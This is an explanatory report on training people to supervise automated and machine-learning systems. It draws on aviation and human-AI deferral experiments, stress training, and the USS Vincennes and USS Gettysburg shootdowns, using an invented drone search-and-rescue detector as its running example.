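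Trainees are unlikely to meet enough failures by chance. If a detector makes a serious mistake on one image in 100, about 60 per cent of trainees who practise on 50 random images will see no mistakes. Instructors have to add failures, but they can add too many. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether this was their first or second failure. They found that failures affected people more strongly than good performance did. A trainee who has just seen ten mistakes in 50 images may start checking everything, which an operator with three drones has no time to do. A sensible compromise might be to begin with many failures, tell trainees the true rate, and finish with sessions close to that rate.

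### Emergencies that don't follow the script

A trainee may know that a failure is possible and still not recognise it when it happens. The best-known evidence is a 2013 study in which Steve Casner of NASA and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots a series of emergencies in a realistic simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2015) reports that all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones pilots practise in training, but that they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in ways they had not met before.

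Geven thinks that routine drills leave out recognising an emergency in its many possible forms. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail can practise the response without having to work out what is wrong. The Lion Air crews, by contrast, had to recognise a runaway stabiliser among several other warnings. Casner advised trainers to "change it up and sometimes take them by surprise". The experiment measured only what the pilots could do after existing training, so it did not test that advice.

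Researchers in the Netherlands tested it in 2018. They put 20 airline pilots in a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of them knew little about. Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs with engine or rudder failures, which took about half an hour of flying. In the predictable group, ten pilots knew which failure was coming and how to respond, and they finished all the runs of one kind before starting the next. The other ten had the same kinds of failure in mixed order, with changes in the wind, the timing and the side of the aircraft affected. Before the first of each pair of runs, they knew only that something would go wrong.

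The main test combined the failures in a new way. One engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. At low speed, the uneven thrust could then overpower the controls, so a pilot who slowed down as usual and added power could roll out of control. The pilots had practised flying with uneven thrust but not landing with it. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Two of the ten with predictable practice did, and four lost control in the air.

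The samples were small, but the difference is too large to attribute easily to chance. A difference in ability between the groups is also an unlikely explanation. To balance the groups, the researchers had moved two instructors and a pilot with extra experience of light twin-engine aircraft into the group with predictable practice, which, if anything, should have helped that group.

During practice, the pilots with varied runs generally took longer to identify the failures, so an airline that compared the two courses by how smoothly the training went might have chosen the worse one. In another surprise test, the airspeed indicator gave false readings, which neither group had practised, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, without making them better at handling every kind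 of surprise. The tests came soon after the practice, so they did not measure how long the benefit lasts.

Both experiments used conventional aircraft. The case for varied practice is probably stronger with machine-learning systems, because they fail in more ways. But instructors can only vary the failures they know about. The search service could start with the detector's real mistakes, collected from different terrain and weather, and present them without telling trainees which kind to expect.

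### Teaching people when to rely on a model

Two experiments come closer to the drone operator's problem of deciding, case by case, whether to accept a model's answer. In the first, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), 150 online workers could either answer questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or let a simulated AI answer. The researchers had made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

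Fifty of the workers had a lesson first. They tried nine questions, found out whether they and the AI had been right, looked at similar examples and then wrote a rule about when to trust the AI. A good rule would name a topic, such as music. Only 25 of the 50 wrote accurate rules. Some of the others generalised too far, deciding, for instance, that the AI was good at questions about people when it was only good at questions about musicians. Another 50 workers had a lesson that highlighted important words but did not show the similar examples, and only 14 of them wrote accurate rules.

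Each worker then answered 15 questions, each scored from 0 to 100 on how closely the answer matched the correct one. In the main teaching group, workers with accurate rules averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. This gap may exaggerate the value of the rules, because people who are good at spotting patterns may also be good at answering questions. The main teaching group as a whole averaged 58.2, and a third group with no lesson averaged 57.6. That comparison is also imperfect, because only the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

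Since so many people had trouble finding the rules, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had software find them. Onboarding here means a short course on working with a particular model. They prepared it in four steps:

1. People do the task with and without the model, which reveals when they rely on it and when they would do better not to.
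2. An algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people's habits lead to mistakes.
3. A language model describes each group in words, using cases from outside the group to make the description more exact.
4. Trainees learn whether to use or ignore the model's answer in each group.

The algorithm picks groups by how many mistakes a rule would prevent:

*gain = mistakes people make by habit − mistakes they would make by following the rule*

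Suppose drone operators misjudge 30 of every 100 woodland sightings, but would misjudge only 18 if they ignored the detector in woodland and relied on the thermal camera. Teaching them that rule would prevent 12 mistakes per 100 sightings if they followed it. Designers of a short course could choose what to teach by making the same calculation for other rules, then allowing for how often each situation occurs and how much harm the mistakes do.

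Mozannar and colleagues tried this on two tasks with real models. In one, about 50 people per condition each looked for traffic lights in 20 blurred photographs of roads. In the other, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
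| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with model, no onboarding | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with model, after onboarding | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| The same, plus advice on each case about using the model | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Advice on each case, no onboarding | 81.4 | 69.8 |

Without onboarding, people using the traffic-light model did slightly worse than the model alone or people alone. Onboarding added 5.4 percentage points, though given the size of the groups, the true gain could plausibly be from about 2 to 9 points. It also cut the average time per photograph from 7.8 seconds to 5.9.

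On the exam questions, onboarding made no real difference. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the model was much better than the people and its explanations often revealed which answers were uncertain. If so, onboarding can help most when the person and the model are about equally good but make different mistakes, and when the model gives few clues about which answers to doubt. These conditions may well hold for a drone operator working with a detector.

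It is less clear how much the particular rules mattered. Another group learned rules produced by a different method of finding a model's weak spots, and scored 80.4 per cent on the traffic lights. This was not significantly better than having no onboarding, and the researchers conclude that familiarity with the task cannot explain the whole gain from their own course. But the two courses differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. The participants were online workers doing a short task, so the experiment is also weak evidence about people who watch a screen for a whole shift.

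### Knowing when to step in

The supervisor of a moving machine also has to choose the right moment to intervene. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied this with 11 novices, 11 people with some relevant experience and 5 experts. Each person watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems and could intervene once in each, by giving the robot a point to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much ground the robot covered.

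Novices intervened earliest, usually in response to obvious signs such as the robot standing still. People with some experience and experts gave it more time to recover on its own. Help from novices did not significantly change the area the robot covered, while help from the other two groups clearly improved coverage. Timing only partly explained this difference. In one tunnel system, novices and people with some experience directed the robot into a narrow passage, while experts guided it away from the trouble. In another, the robot did better alone than with human help, because its mistake came late in the mission and few people noticed it.

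These results are evidence about experience rather than training. The experts had used the simulator for between one and five years, and may have differed from the novices in other ways. The statistical tests also appear to treat the 108 interventions as independent, though 27 people made four each, so the differences are less certain than reported. Still, the study suggests a useful exercise in which trainees watch recordings of a machine getting into difficulty and sometimes recovering, and learn how long to wait before helping.

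Jiang and colleagues would rather have robots adapt to each operator's expertise than try to train everyone to behave like an expert. Most of their participants, particularly the novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. Such requests would help when a robot is stuck, but not when its detector misses a hiker, because nothing would prompt the robot to ask.

### More trust or better judgement?

A course about a machine might simply teach people to trust it more, which is easy to miss because more trust alone can raise average accuracy. Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Before training, an operator accepts 56 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, handling 66 cases correctly. After a course that builds only trust, the operator accepts 72 of the right ones and rejects 6 of the wrong ones, handling 78 correctly. Overall accuracy has risen by 12 points,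 but the operator now accepts four more of the machine's mistakes, and in safety-critical work those may be the cases that matter most. Tests of a course should therefore measure operators' accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations.

The question-answering experiment gives the objection some support. After the main lesson, workers seemed better at recognising which questions they could answer themselves, but hardly better at recognising when the AI was right. They let the AI answer 55 per cent of the questions, although it was right on only 47 per cent. On the questions they gave the AI, they scored 50.7, barely more than the 46.7 expected from choosing those questions at random. Even workers who had written accurate rules scored only 53.4 on them, and Mozannar and colleagues note that people often did not follow their own rules. On the questions they kept for themselves, workers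 scored 67.6, compared with 57.6 for the untaught group.

The traffic-light experiment is more encouraging. People used the button to accept the model's answer on 16.5 per cent of photographs without onboarding and 25.5 per cent after it. Greater reliance alone can't explain why they got 82.6 per cent right after onboarding. If they had accepted the model's answers at random, they would have scored between the 78.5 per cent of people alone and the 79.0 per cent of the model alone. The trained people were probably choosing, at least to some extent, the right moments to use the model. When people also received advice on each photograph, they accepted the model's answer 66.5 per cent of the time but were no more accurate.

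People's confidence is a poor way to tell the difference. In the tunnel experiment, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average and experts at 6.8, while people with some experience averaged only 4.2. These averages come from just 19 people, but they fit a familiar pattern in which people need some knowledge to see how much they don't know. A service that evaluates a course by asking trainees how confident they feel could certify the wrong people.

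Understanding a machine may not be enough for a team to perform well with it. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) cites an experiment in which people who learned alongside a search-and-rescue robot came to understand it better, but their teams did not necessarily perform better. A training standard therefore has to test operators' decisions under a realistic workload, as well as their knowledge of how the machine works.

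### Skills that fade

Operators also lose skills they don't use, as Bainbridge warned, and mental skills may fade more than manual ones. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and Recker, 2014) tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still handle the controls and scan the instruments, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

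These pilots worked with programmed automation, but a learned detector takes over even more of this kind of thinking. A rescue service that rehearses only the drone controls may be refreshing the skill least likely to fade. Each month, it could also have operators search a set of recorded images without the detector, then compare their results with earlier ones. This would also reveal detector mistakes that nobody had noticed, which the instructor could add to the course.

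Maathuis and Cools propose that much of the learning should happen on the job, with military operators and an AI continually learning from each other. Their paper is a proposal, not a test of training. It consists of a mathematical model and a simulated planning session for an attack on an air-defence network, with no human participants. One equation in the model sets how quickly the AI gains or loses authority to act:

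*change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared situation awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty*

The simulated session starts with trust at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. At these values, the awareness and uncertainty terms are both 0.0875 and cancel out, so the AI's authority initially grows because of trust alone. The person and the AI both improve for the first 30 minutes, then trust collapses and the AI abruptly loses its authority. Maathuis and Cools chose the equations and starting values, so this result illustrates their assumptions and doesn't show whether real teams would learn this way.

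The equation for human expertise also omits skill loss through lack of practice. Expertise rises with feedback from the AI and falls with mental workload, so in the model an operator with a light workload and steady feedback would never lose skill, even if the AI did all the work. A trial with real crews would have to test people without the AI, before and after months of working with it. If the AI learns from its operators, the trial would also have to account for both changing together, because what the operators have learned about the AI's failures may go out of date.

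## What does stress do to a trained crew, and can people be prepared for it?

Most experiments on training test people who are rested, safe and free to concentrate. Operators often have to use their training in worse conditions, such as the fifth hour of an attack or the end of a night shift with two alarms sounding. "Stress" covers several problems, and a designer has to separate them because pressure can make one operator follow a machine blindly and another ignore it.

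### How pressure changes reliance on a machine

Frightened people take in less of what is around them. *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior* (Easterbrook, 1959) argued that people under strong emotion use fewer cues and drop the peripheral ones first. This can help with a simple task by removing distractions, but it does harm when the important cue is at the edge of the screen. In *Decision making under stress* (Keinan, 1987), students who expected electric shocks were more likely to choose an answer before looking at all the options.

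When stress narrows the attention of someone supervising a machine, the effect depends on where the machine's output appears. In the invented drone search service, an operator who stares at the detector's flashing box may stop checking the thermal camera and so rely too much on the detector. An operator who is fixed on a drone drifting toward a cliff may not notice when the detector marks the missing hiker on another screen.

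Time pressure works differently, by leaving operators too little time to check. If sightings arrive every 10 seconds and a proper check takes 12, even a calm operator has to accept or reject some of them without checking them. Rice and Keller (2009), in *Automation reliance under time pressure*, found that people followed an automated aid more when they had less time. That is sensible if the aid is better than a hurried person's own judgement, but dangerous if the conditions that cause the hurry also make the aid perform badly. However, operators under time pressure will skip an aid that takes a long time to read.

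Overload means having too many tasks at once, even if none of them is urgent. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. People whose system had constant reliability noticed about a third of its failures, while those whose system varied in reliability noticed about four-fifths. When monitoring the system was their only task, people noticed nearly all its failures. Overload can also lead people to silence a machine's warnings. *Why are people turning off our alarms?* (Sorkin, 1988) discusses a fatal 1987 train collision in Maryland in which the crew of one train had muted a warning whistle in the cab.

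Long periods of monotony cause problems even before an emergency begins. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised simulated vehicles for four hours with little to do and spent much of that time distracted. Operators in this state rely on the machine by default. When they suddenly have to deal with a problem, they may hastily accept the machine's first suggestion or ignore the machine altogether. An Air France crew did the latter in 2009, on a night flight over the Atlantic that crashed, killing all 228 people on board. More than three and a half hours into the flight, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. According to the French investigators' final report, a stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it.

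Expectation is the hardest of these for a crew to notice in itself, and it can lead the crew to trust a machine too much and too little within the same minute. People who expect an attack tend to read an ambiguous signal as one. They don't check machine output that fits the expectation, and they may misread or explain away output that contradicts it.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and was climbing on its way to Dubai. The ship's Aegis system tracked it correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the system's recordings with what the crew had reported:

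| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude shortly before launch | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 455 knots |
| IFF reply | A type that civilian aircraft use | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The crew of the Vincennes faced nearly all the pressures at once. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and a sharp turn had thrown loose equipment around the control room. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. Intelligence reports had placed F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and 14 months earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. One officer on the Vincennes warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and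 the captain acknowledged the warning.

Fogarty concluded that once an operator had reported the military code, others unconsciously distorted what they saw to fit it, which his report calls "scenario fulfillment". Automation bias would have been a smaller problem that morning, since a crew that believed Aegis's figures for altitude and speed would have had less reason to fire.

The crew misread good data, but the equipment made that easy to do. To question an aircraft by IFF, the operator had to place a marker over it by hand and keep moving the marker as the aircraft flew. The marker probably stayed over the airfield, where it picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Altitude appeared only as a number on a small screen, so an operator had to remember earlier numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Dotterway's 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School adds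 that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was nearby and could see the same aircraft, judged that it was no threat. He wasn't fighting a gun battle, which supports the idea that stress mattered. But the aircraft also wasn't heading for his ship, so he had less to lose by waiting.

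### What the Navy learned about decisions

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran through most of the 1990s. Cannon-Bowers and Salas collected much of the work in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998).

Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996), in *Decision making in complex naval command-and-control environments*, studied how officers decide in practice by reviewing 14 incidents in detail with the people involved. The officers mostly recognised a situation as a familiar type and responded as that type required, rarely comparing several courses of action. Training them to list options would therefore have been of little use. Their decisions went wrong when they misidentified the situation, so they needed help identifying it correctly.

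TADMUS researchers built an experimental display around this finding. It plotted an aircraft's recent height and distance as a line, so that an officer could see a climb without remembering numbers. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the aircraft being hostile, along with the assumptions each view required. This made it harder to forget an inconvenient fact. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) tested the display with pairs of experienced officers in simulated engagements. Officers using it asked fewer clarifying questions, picked out more of the important aircraft early and took more defensive measures against real threats.

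These results are encouraging and the task was realistic, but few officers took part, and a simulator can't reproduce the fear of being hit. The display also had accurate data, as the Vincennes did. Wrong data would probably be more persuasive in a clear graph than in a confusing one.

Other TADMUS studies concerned the team. Under pressure, people tend to concentrate on their own job and stop passing on what others need. In *Adaptive team coordination*, Entin and Serfaty (1999) taught naval teams to recognise signs of rising stress and change how they worked together. For example, members learned to send important information before anyone asked for it, which saves the time and attention that a question takes. The trained teams improved and did better than a comparison group. In a related course, teams reviewed their own performance after exercises instead of listening to an instructor's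 verdict. They used set headings, including how well members had passed on information and corrected each other's mistakes.

On the Vincennes, sending information sooner might have spread the false report of a military code faster. The habit of correcting each other is more relevant, because someone in the control room could read the altitude, and a crew that had practised challenging wrong reports would have been more likely to listen to that person.

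### Does stress exposure training work?

Driskell and Johnston describe stress exposure training, which has three stages, in a chapter of the TADMUS book. For the drone service, an instructor would first explain how stress affects people, for instance that operators may stop looking at the thermal camera without realising it. The operators would then learn skills to counter these effects, such as scanning the screens in a fixed order, deciding which drone to neglect, and breathing slowly. Finally, they would practise searches under rising pressure, perhaps starting with wind noise and then adding a lost link, a second sighting and a shouting team leader.

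Operators should be able to do the task in calm conditions before trainers add stress, because people learn a new skill badly when they are frightened. Putting them straight into a crisis may teach them mainly that they can't cope.

The best-known evidence is *The effect of stress inoculation training on anxiety and performance* (1996), by Saunders, Driskell and colleagues. Stress inoculation is an older clinical method with the same three stages. The meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies, covered 37 studies with 1,837 participants. It measured effects as correlations, on which 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect relationship:

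| Outcome | Average correlation with training |
|---|---|
| Less anxiety about performing | 0.51 |
| Less anxiety in general at the time | 0.37 |
| Better performance under stress | 0.30 |

A correlation of 0.30 means, roughly, that the average trained person does better than 73 per cent of untrained people. That is a useful gain for a short course. But training improved how people felt more than how well they performed, which is another reason not to judge a course by trainees' feelings.

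Much of the research behind these averages dealt with problems such as exam nerves, which are very different from the stress of being on a ship under attack. Saunders and colleagues found no sign that the method worked only in laboratories or only for particular kinds of people, which makes it more reasonable to apply it elsewhere. Some evidence also comes from more dangerous work. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, tested 27 police officers who had to shoot at an opponent. The officers' aim got worse when the opponent could fire back with painful soap cartridges. Officers who then practised for four sessions against an opponent who fired back no longer shot worse under this threat, and the benefit was still there four months later. The aim of officers who practised without the threat still suffered as much as before.

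Training for every source of stress separately would be expensive. In *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) used two laboratory tasks and found that people kept the benefit of stress training when they faced a different stressor or a different task. This result is partly at odds with the experiment on airline pilots, in which varied practice helped in one surprise test but not in another. Perhaps composure transfers more easily than knowledge of how a particular aircraft or detector fails.

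That would limit what the training can do for people who supervise machines. It can keep an operator scanning all the screens, but it can't help the operator recognize that one of them is wrong.

### USS Gettysburg

Thirty-six years after the Vincennes incident, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, was defending the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, its crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for cruise missiles and fired a missile at each. The first missile destroyed its target after both aviators had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

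The Navy released a heavily redacted report of its investigation a year later. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) and Air Force Times reconstruct the evening from it. Times are in UTC and differ by about a minute between accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 18:15 | Gettysburg loses Link 16, the data link on which ships and aircraft share positions and identities |
| Soon after 21:00 | The link comes back |
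| 23:23 | The crew detects two tracks coming towards the ships |
| 23:24 | The crew announces that it is engaging the first track, and fires |
| About 40 seconds later | It fires at the second |
| 23:25 | A lawyer on the strike group's staff notices friendly symbols where the "missile" should be, and a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| About 23:30 | The staff officer in charge of the watch still has not ordered a halt |

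The Houthi attacks had started sooner than the crew expected and had gone on for hours. People on Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were descending towards the ships, as a missile might, and had switched off their electronic warfare equipment to land. One had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Business Insider reports that investigators thought fatigue may also have contributed.

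#### Equipment

A working IFF would probably have prevented the attack. Shukla reports that the ship's log recorded an average of eleven failures a day in the encrypted IFF during the week before. It failed five more times in the last five hours, and the crew did not report these failures to the strike group. TWZ adds that the operators on duty when the ship fired did not know the IFF was not working.

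Other sources of information were also poor. Investigators still listed a problem with the positions aircraft reported over Link 16. The radar plane overhead had radar trouble, and Gettysburg had kept its own radar coverage reduced until shortly before the engagements so that its helicopter could land.

Some illustrative arithmetic explains why it mattered that the operators didn't know about the IFF. Suppose nine of every ten unidentified tracks near the carrier are friendly jets and one is a missile. If IFF fails to get an answer from only 1 per cent of friendly jets, a track that doesn't answer is a missile with a probability of

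*0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92 per cent.*

If a fault means that 40 per cent of friendly jets go unanswered, the probability falls to

*0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.40) ≈ 22 per cent.*

A missing IFF reply looks the same on the screen whether the aircraft is hostile or the IFF has failed. An operator who thinks the IFF works will treat silence as strong evidence of an enemy, which would be reasonable if the IFF did work. The investigation, as quoted in Air Force Times, called the crew's assumption about both systems "expectation and false belief".

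#### Operating concept

The strike group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander may act unless a superior forbids it. This saves time against fast missiles, but it also means that silence counts as permission, so the staff's five minutes of uncertainty left Gettysburg free to keep shooting. The crew had targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire.

Shukla notes that the arrangement suits a force whose systems all work and whose commanders can see what is going on. Nobody tightened the rules when the IFF and the data link began to fail. The concept also put an officer on the carrier in charge of the fighters and Gettysburg's captain in charge of missile defence, so safe engagements depended on close coordination between the two ships.

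They had not done so that day. Aviators could not recall anyone from the cruiser's air-defence team attending the planning meeting, and the crew had only a couple of printed slides from it, which did not include the plan for the defending fighters. When the Houthis responded early and the strike group reassigned strike aircraft to defence, Gettysburg's captain was surprised enough to call his superiors.

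#### Training

Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. One official told investigators that the group had wanted more than two days of sailing together before the deployment, because the crews had worked through a list of exercises without time to repeat any that went badly. So Gettysburg's crew had little practice with this carrier's routines, including how its jets returned to the ship.

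*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), a short account, lists three contributing causes, which are too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. TADMUS had tried to teach something close to this 30 years earlier. The public findings don't show whether Gettysburg's crew had received that kind of training, so we can't tell from this case whether the training fails or the Navy had stopped giving enough of it.

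#### Weighing the causes

Fleet Forces Command's summary oddly doesn't mention the equipment, even though a senior officer told TWZ that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. The IFF problem turned out to affect other ships besides cruisers. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives and relieved the captain of command.

Other ships also had the IFF fault, which shows that this crew was not to blame for its bad equipment. But more than 30 American warships took part in the fighting, and no other is known to have shot down a friendly jet, so the fault alone was evidently not enough to cause the shootdown. The comparison is rough, because ships differed in how often jets flew towards them and how badly their IFF malfunctioned.

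Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Automation bias probably played some part, but the crew was misled mostly by what the machine left out, and people can discount a faulty system only if they know it is faulty. The public version of the investigation doesn't show how far the software's own labels contributed.

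Working IFF, a warning that it had failed, or a list of jets still in the air might each have saved the aircraft, so dividing the blame into percentages makes little sense. A comparison with the Vincennes is more useful, because telling its crew to trust their system more would have been good advice, but the same advice would have made matters worse on Gettysburg. Both crews lacked a reliable way to find out, within a minute or two, which information to trust.

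Two more recent shootdown incidents cannot yet add to this, because investigators have not published findings that would show whether automation played any part in either. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss of three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026 to Kuwaiti air defences, though Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that sources suspected a fighter, not a ground-based missile. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, quotes a preliminary assessment that an American F-16 went down on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft.

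### Designing for a crew under pressure

All this evidence comes from programmed systems or from tasks with no machine to supervise. The effects on people should carry over to learned systems, since fear narrows attention whatever the software. The effects on reliance are much less certain. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kind of help was most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used it differently from the rest. But the puzzles involved no danger, no colleagues and no long wait. Very little published work tests whether stress exposure training helps a crew supervise a learned system, so the measures below are reasonable inferences that still need trials.

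#### Show the fault where people decide

Gettysburg's log recorded the IFF failures, but the operators needed that information beside the track. A label there such as "no reply, IFF unreliable since 18:40" would have made the failures visible to the operators on duty, including those whose attention had narrowed to that one symbol.

A learned detector is harder to label, because it can fail without any component breaking. The drone service could test it during the search by inserting a recorded image of a person once a minute. Suppose the detector normally misses 5 per cent of these images but misses 60 per cent in fog, and the screen shows a warning after two misses in a row. In fog, the warning would appear after four or five minutes on average. In clear weather, a false warning would appear about once in seven hours of flying, which operators could probably tolerate. The test would catch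 only problems that affect the recorded images, so the service would have to use images from many kinds of terrain.

#### Rehearse the degraded mode, with its own rules

A warning is little use if nobody knows what to do differently. For a warship, the rule might be that when IFF is unreliable, the crew needs a second source before firing at anything on the route that returning jets use. During a ten-second check, a missile flying at 280 metres per second gets 2.8 kilometres closer. Commanders should decide in advance how much closer they can let a missile get during a check, because a captain with a minute left will find it hard to work out.

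Crews then have to practise the change of rules. Instructors should sometimes switch off the IFF or feed the detector foggy images without warning. Otherwise the exercise tests only whether crews can follow a procedure once told they need it. The exercise should also include a shift change, because what the previous watch learned can be lost in the handover.

#### Make stopping faster than shooting

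The two launches from Gettysburg were about 40 seconds apart. Suppose a staff officer takes 10 seconds to understand the radio call, 15 to reach someone with authority, and 10 to pass the order to the ship, which takes another 5 to act on it. The total is 40 seconds, too late to stop the second launch. If anyone on the circuit can order a short pause, the officer saves the 15 seconds spent reaching someone with authority, and the ship probably doesn't fire the second missile.

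Crews also need to practise the wording of orders. In American air-defence doctrine, "cease fire" stops further launches but lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" also means stopping those missiles from hitting, if that is technically possible. A frightened officer may not remember the difference. Air Force Times reports that the Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but the staff saw the danger too late to use it.

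A pause leaves ships exposed if the next track is a real missile, so it should expire after a short time or cover only one part of the sky. The Air Force went much further in 2003 when it barred Patriot batteries from firing without permission, which in Hawley's view took them out of the fight. The drone service has an easier choice because one button can make every drone stop and hover at little risk.

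#### Limit what a new or separated crew may do

Gettysburg went into combat as the group's air-defence commander after weeks spent mostly away from the group. The Navy could have required a few days of joint exercises first, or kept the ship on tighter firing rules until it had done them. The Navy could apply tighter rules immediately, even in a war that left no time for exercises.

Such limits work best if they count problems together. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote when he signed off on the investigation that he had failed to assess the "total risk accumulated" in the group. The IFF, the data link, the time apart and the missed planning meeting could each have seemed tolerable on its own. A simple rule might automatically bring in the stricter firing rules when any two of these problems occur together.

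In the drone service, new operators and experienced operators returning from a month away could start with one drone instead of three. Experienced crews should probably do the same when they get a new version of the detector, because they haven't worked with that version before.

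## What happens to training when the model is updated?

A new version of the drone service's detector can be more accurate than the old one and still make searches less reliable. Experienced operators know where the old version fails, so they might check its answers in woodland and accept them on open moorland. If the new version is better in woodland but worse on moorland, they will keep accepting its answers on moorland, where it now makes more mistakes, until they learn where the new version fails.

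### A better model and a worse team

Suppose, for example, that the old model is right on 800 of 1,000 cases. The operator knows exactly which 200 it gets wrong and judges only those, with 90 per cent accuracy, so the team gets 980 right.

The new model is right on 850 cases but wrong on 60 of the 800 that the old model got right. It must therefore be right on 110 of the 200 that the old model got wrong.

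| | Right where the operator accepts the model | Right where the operator judges alone | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 800 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 980 |
| New model, no retraining | 740 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 920 |
| New model, full retraining | 850 of 850 | 135 of 150 | 985 |

Without retraining, the operator accepts all 60 of the updated model's new mistakes. The model's 110 improvements don't help, because the operator still judges those cases without it. With full retraining, the team ends up only five cases better off than before the update.

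The example depends heavily on the assumption that operators know exactly which cases are weak. Real operators rarely do, as the question-answering experiment by Mozannar and colleagues suggests. If the operator recognises only half of the old weak cases, and the improvements are spread evenly among them, the update lowers the team's total from 890 to 885. For an operator who accepts everything, the total rises from 800 to 850. With these figures, the update lowers the total only if the operator recognises more than about 45 per cent of the old weak cases, and the loss is largest for the best-trained crews.

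### Testing the effect on people

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect in an online game. Paid workers decided whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. The researchers assigned the right answers at random, so workers couldn't learn to spot defects. They could only learn to recognize the cases where Marvin was wrong, such as blue squares. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the correct answer computed, but they earned nothing for doing so.

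Each worker judged 150 objects, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. For one group, the update introduced no new mistakes. Marvin might fail only on small blue squares, for example, instead of all blue squares. These teams did better than teams with no update. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right, and these teams did worse than teams with no update.

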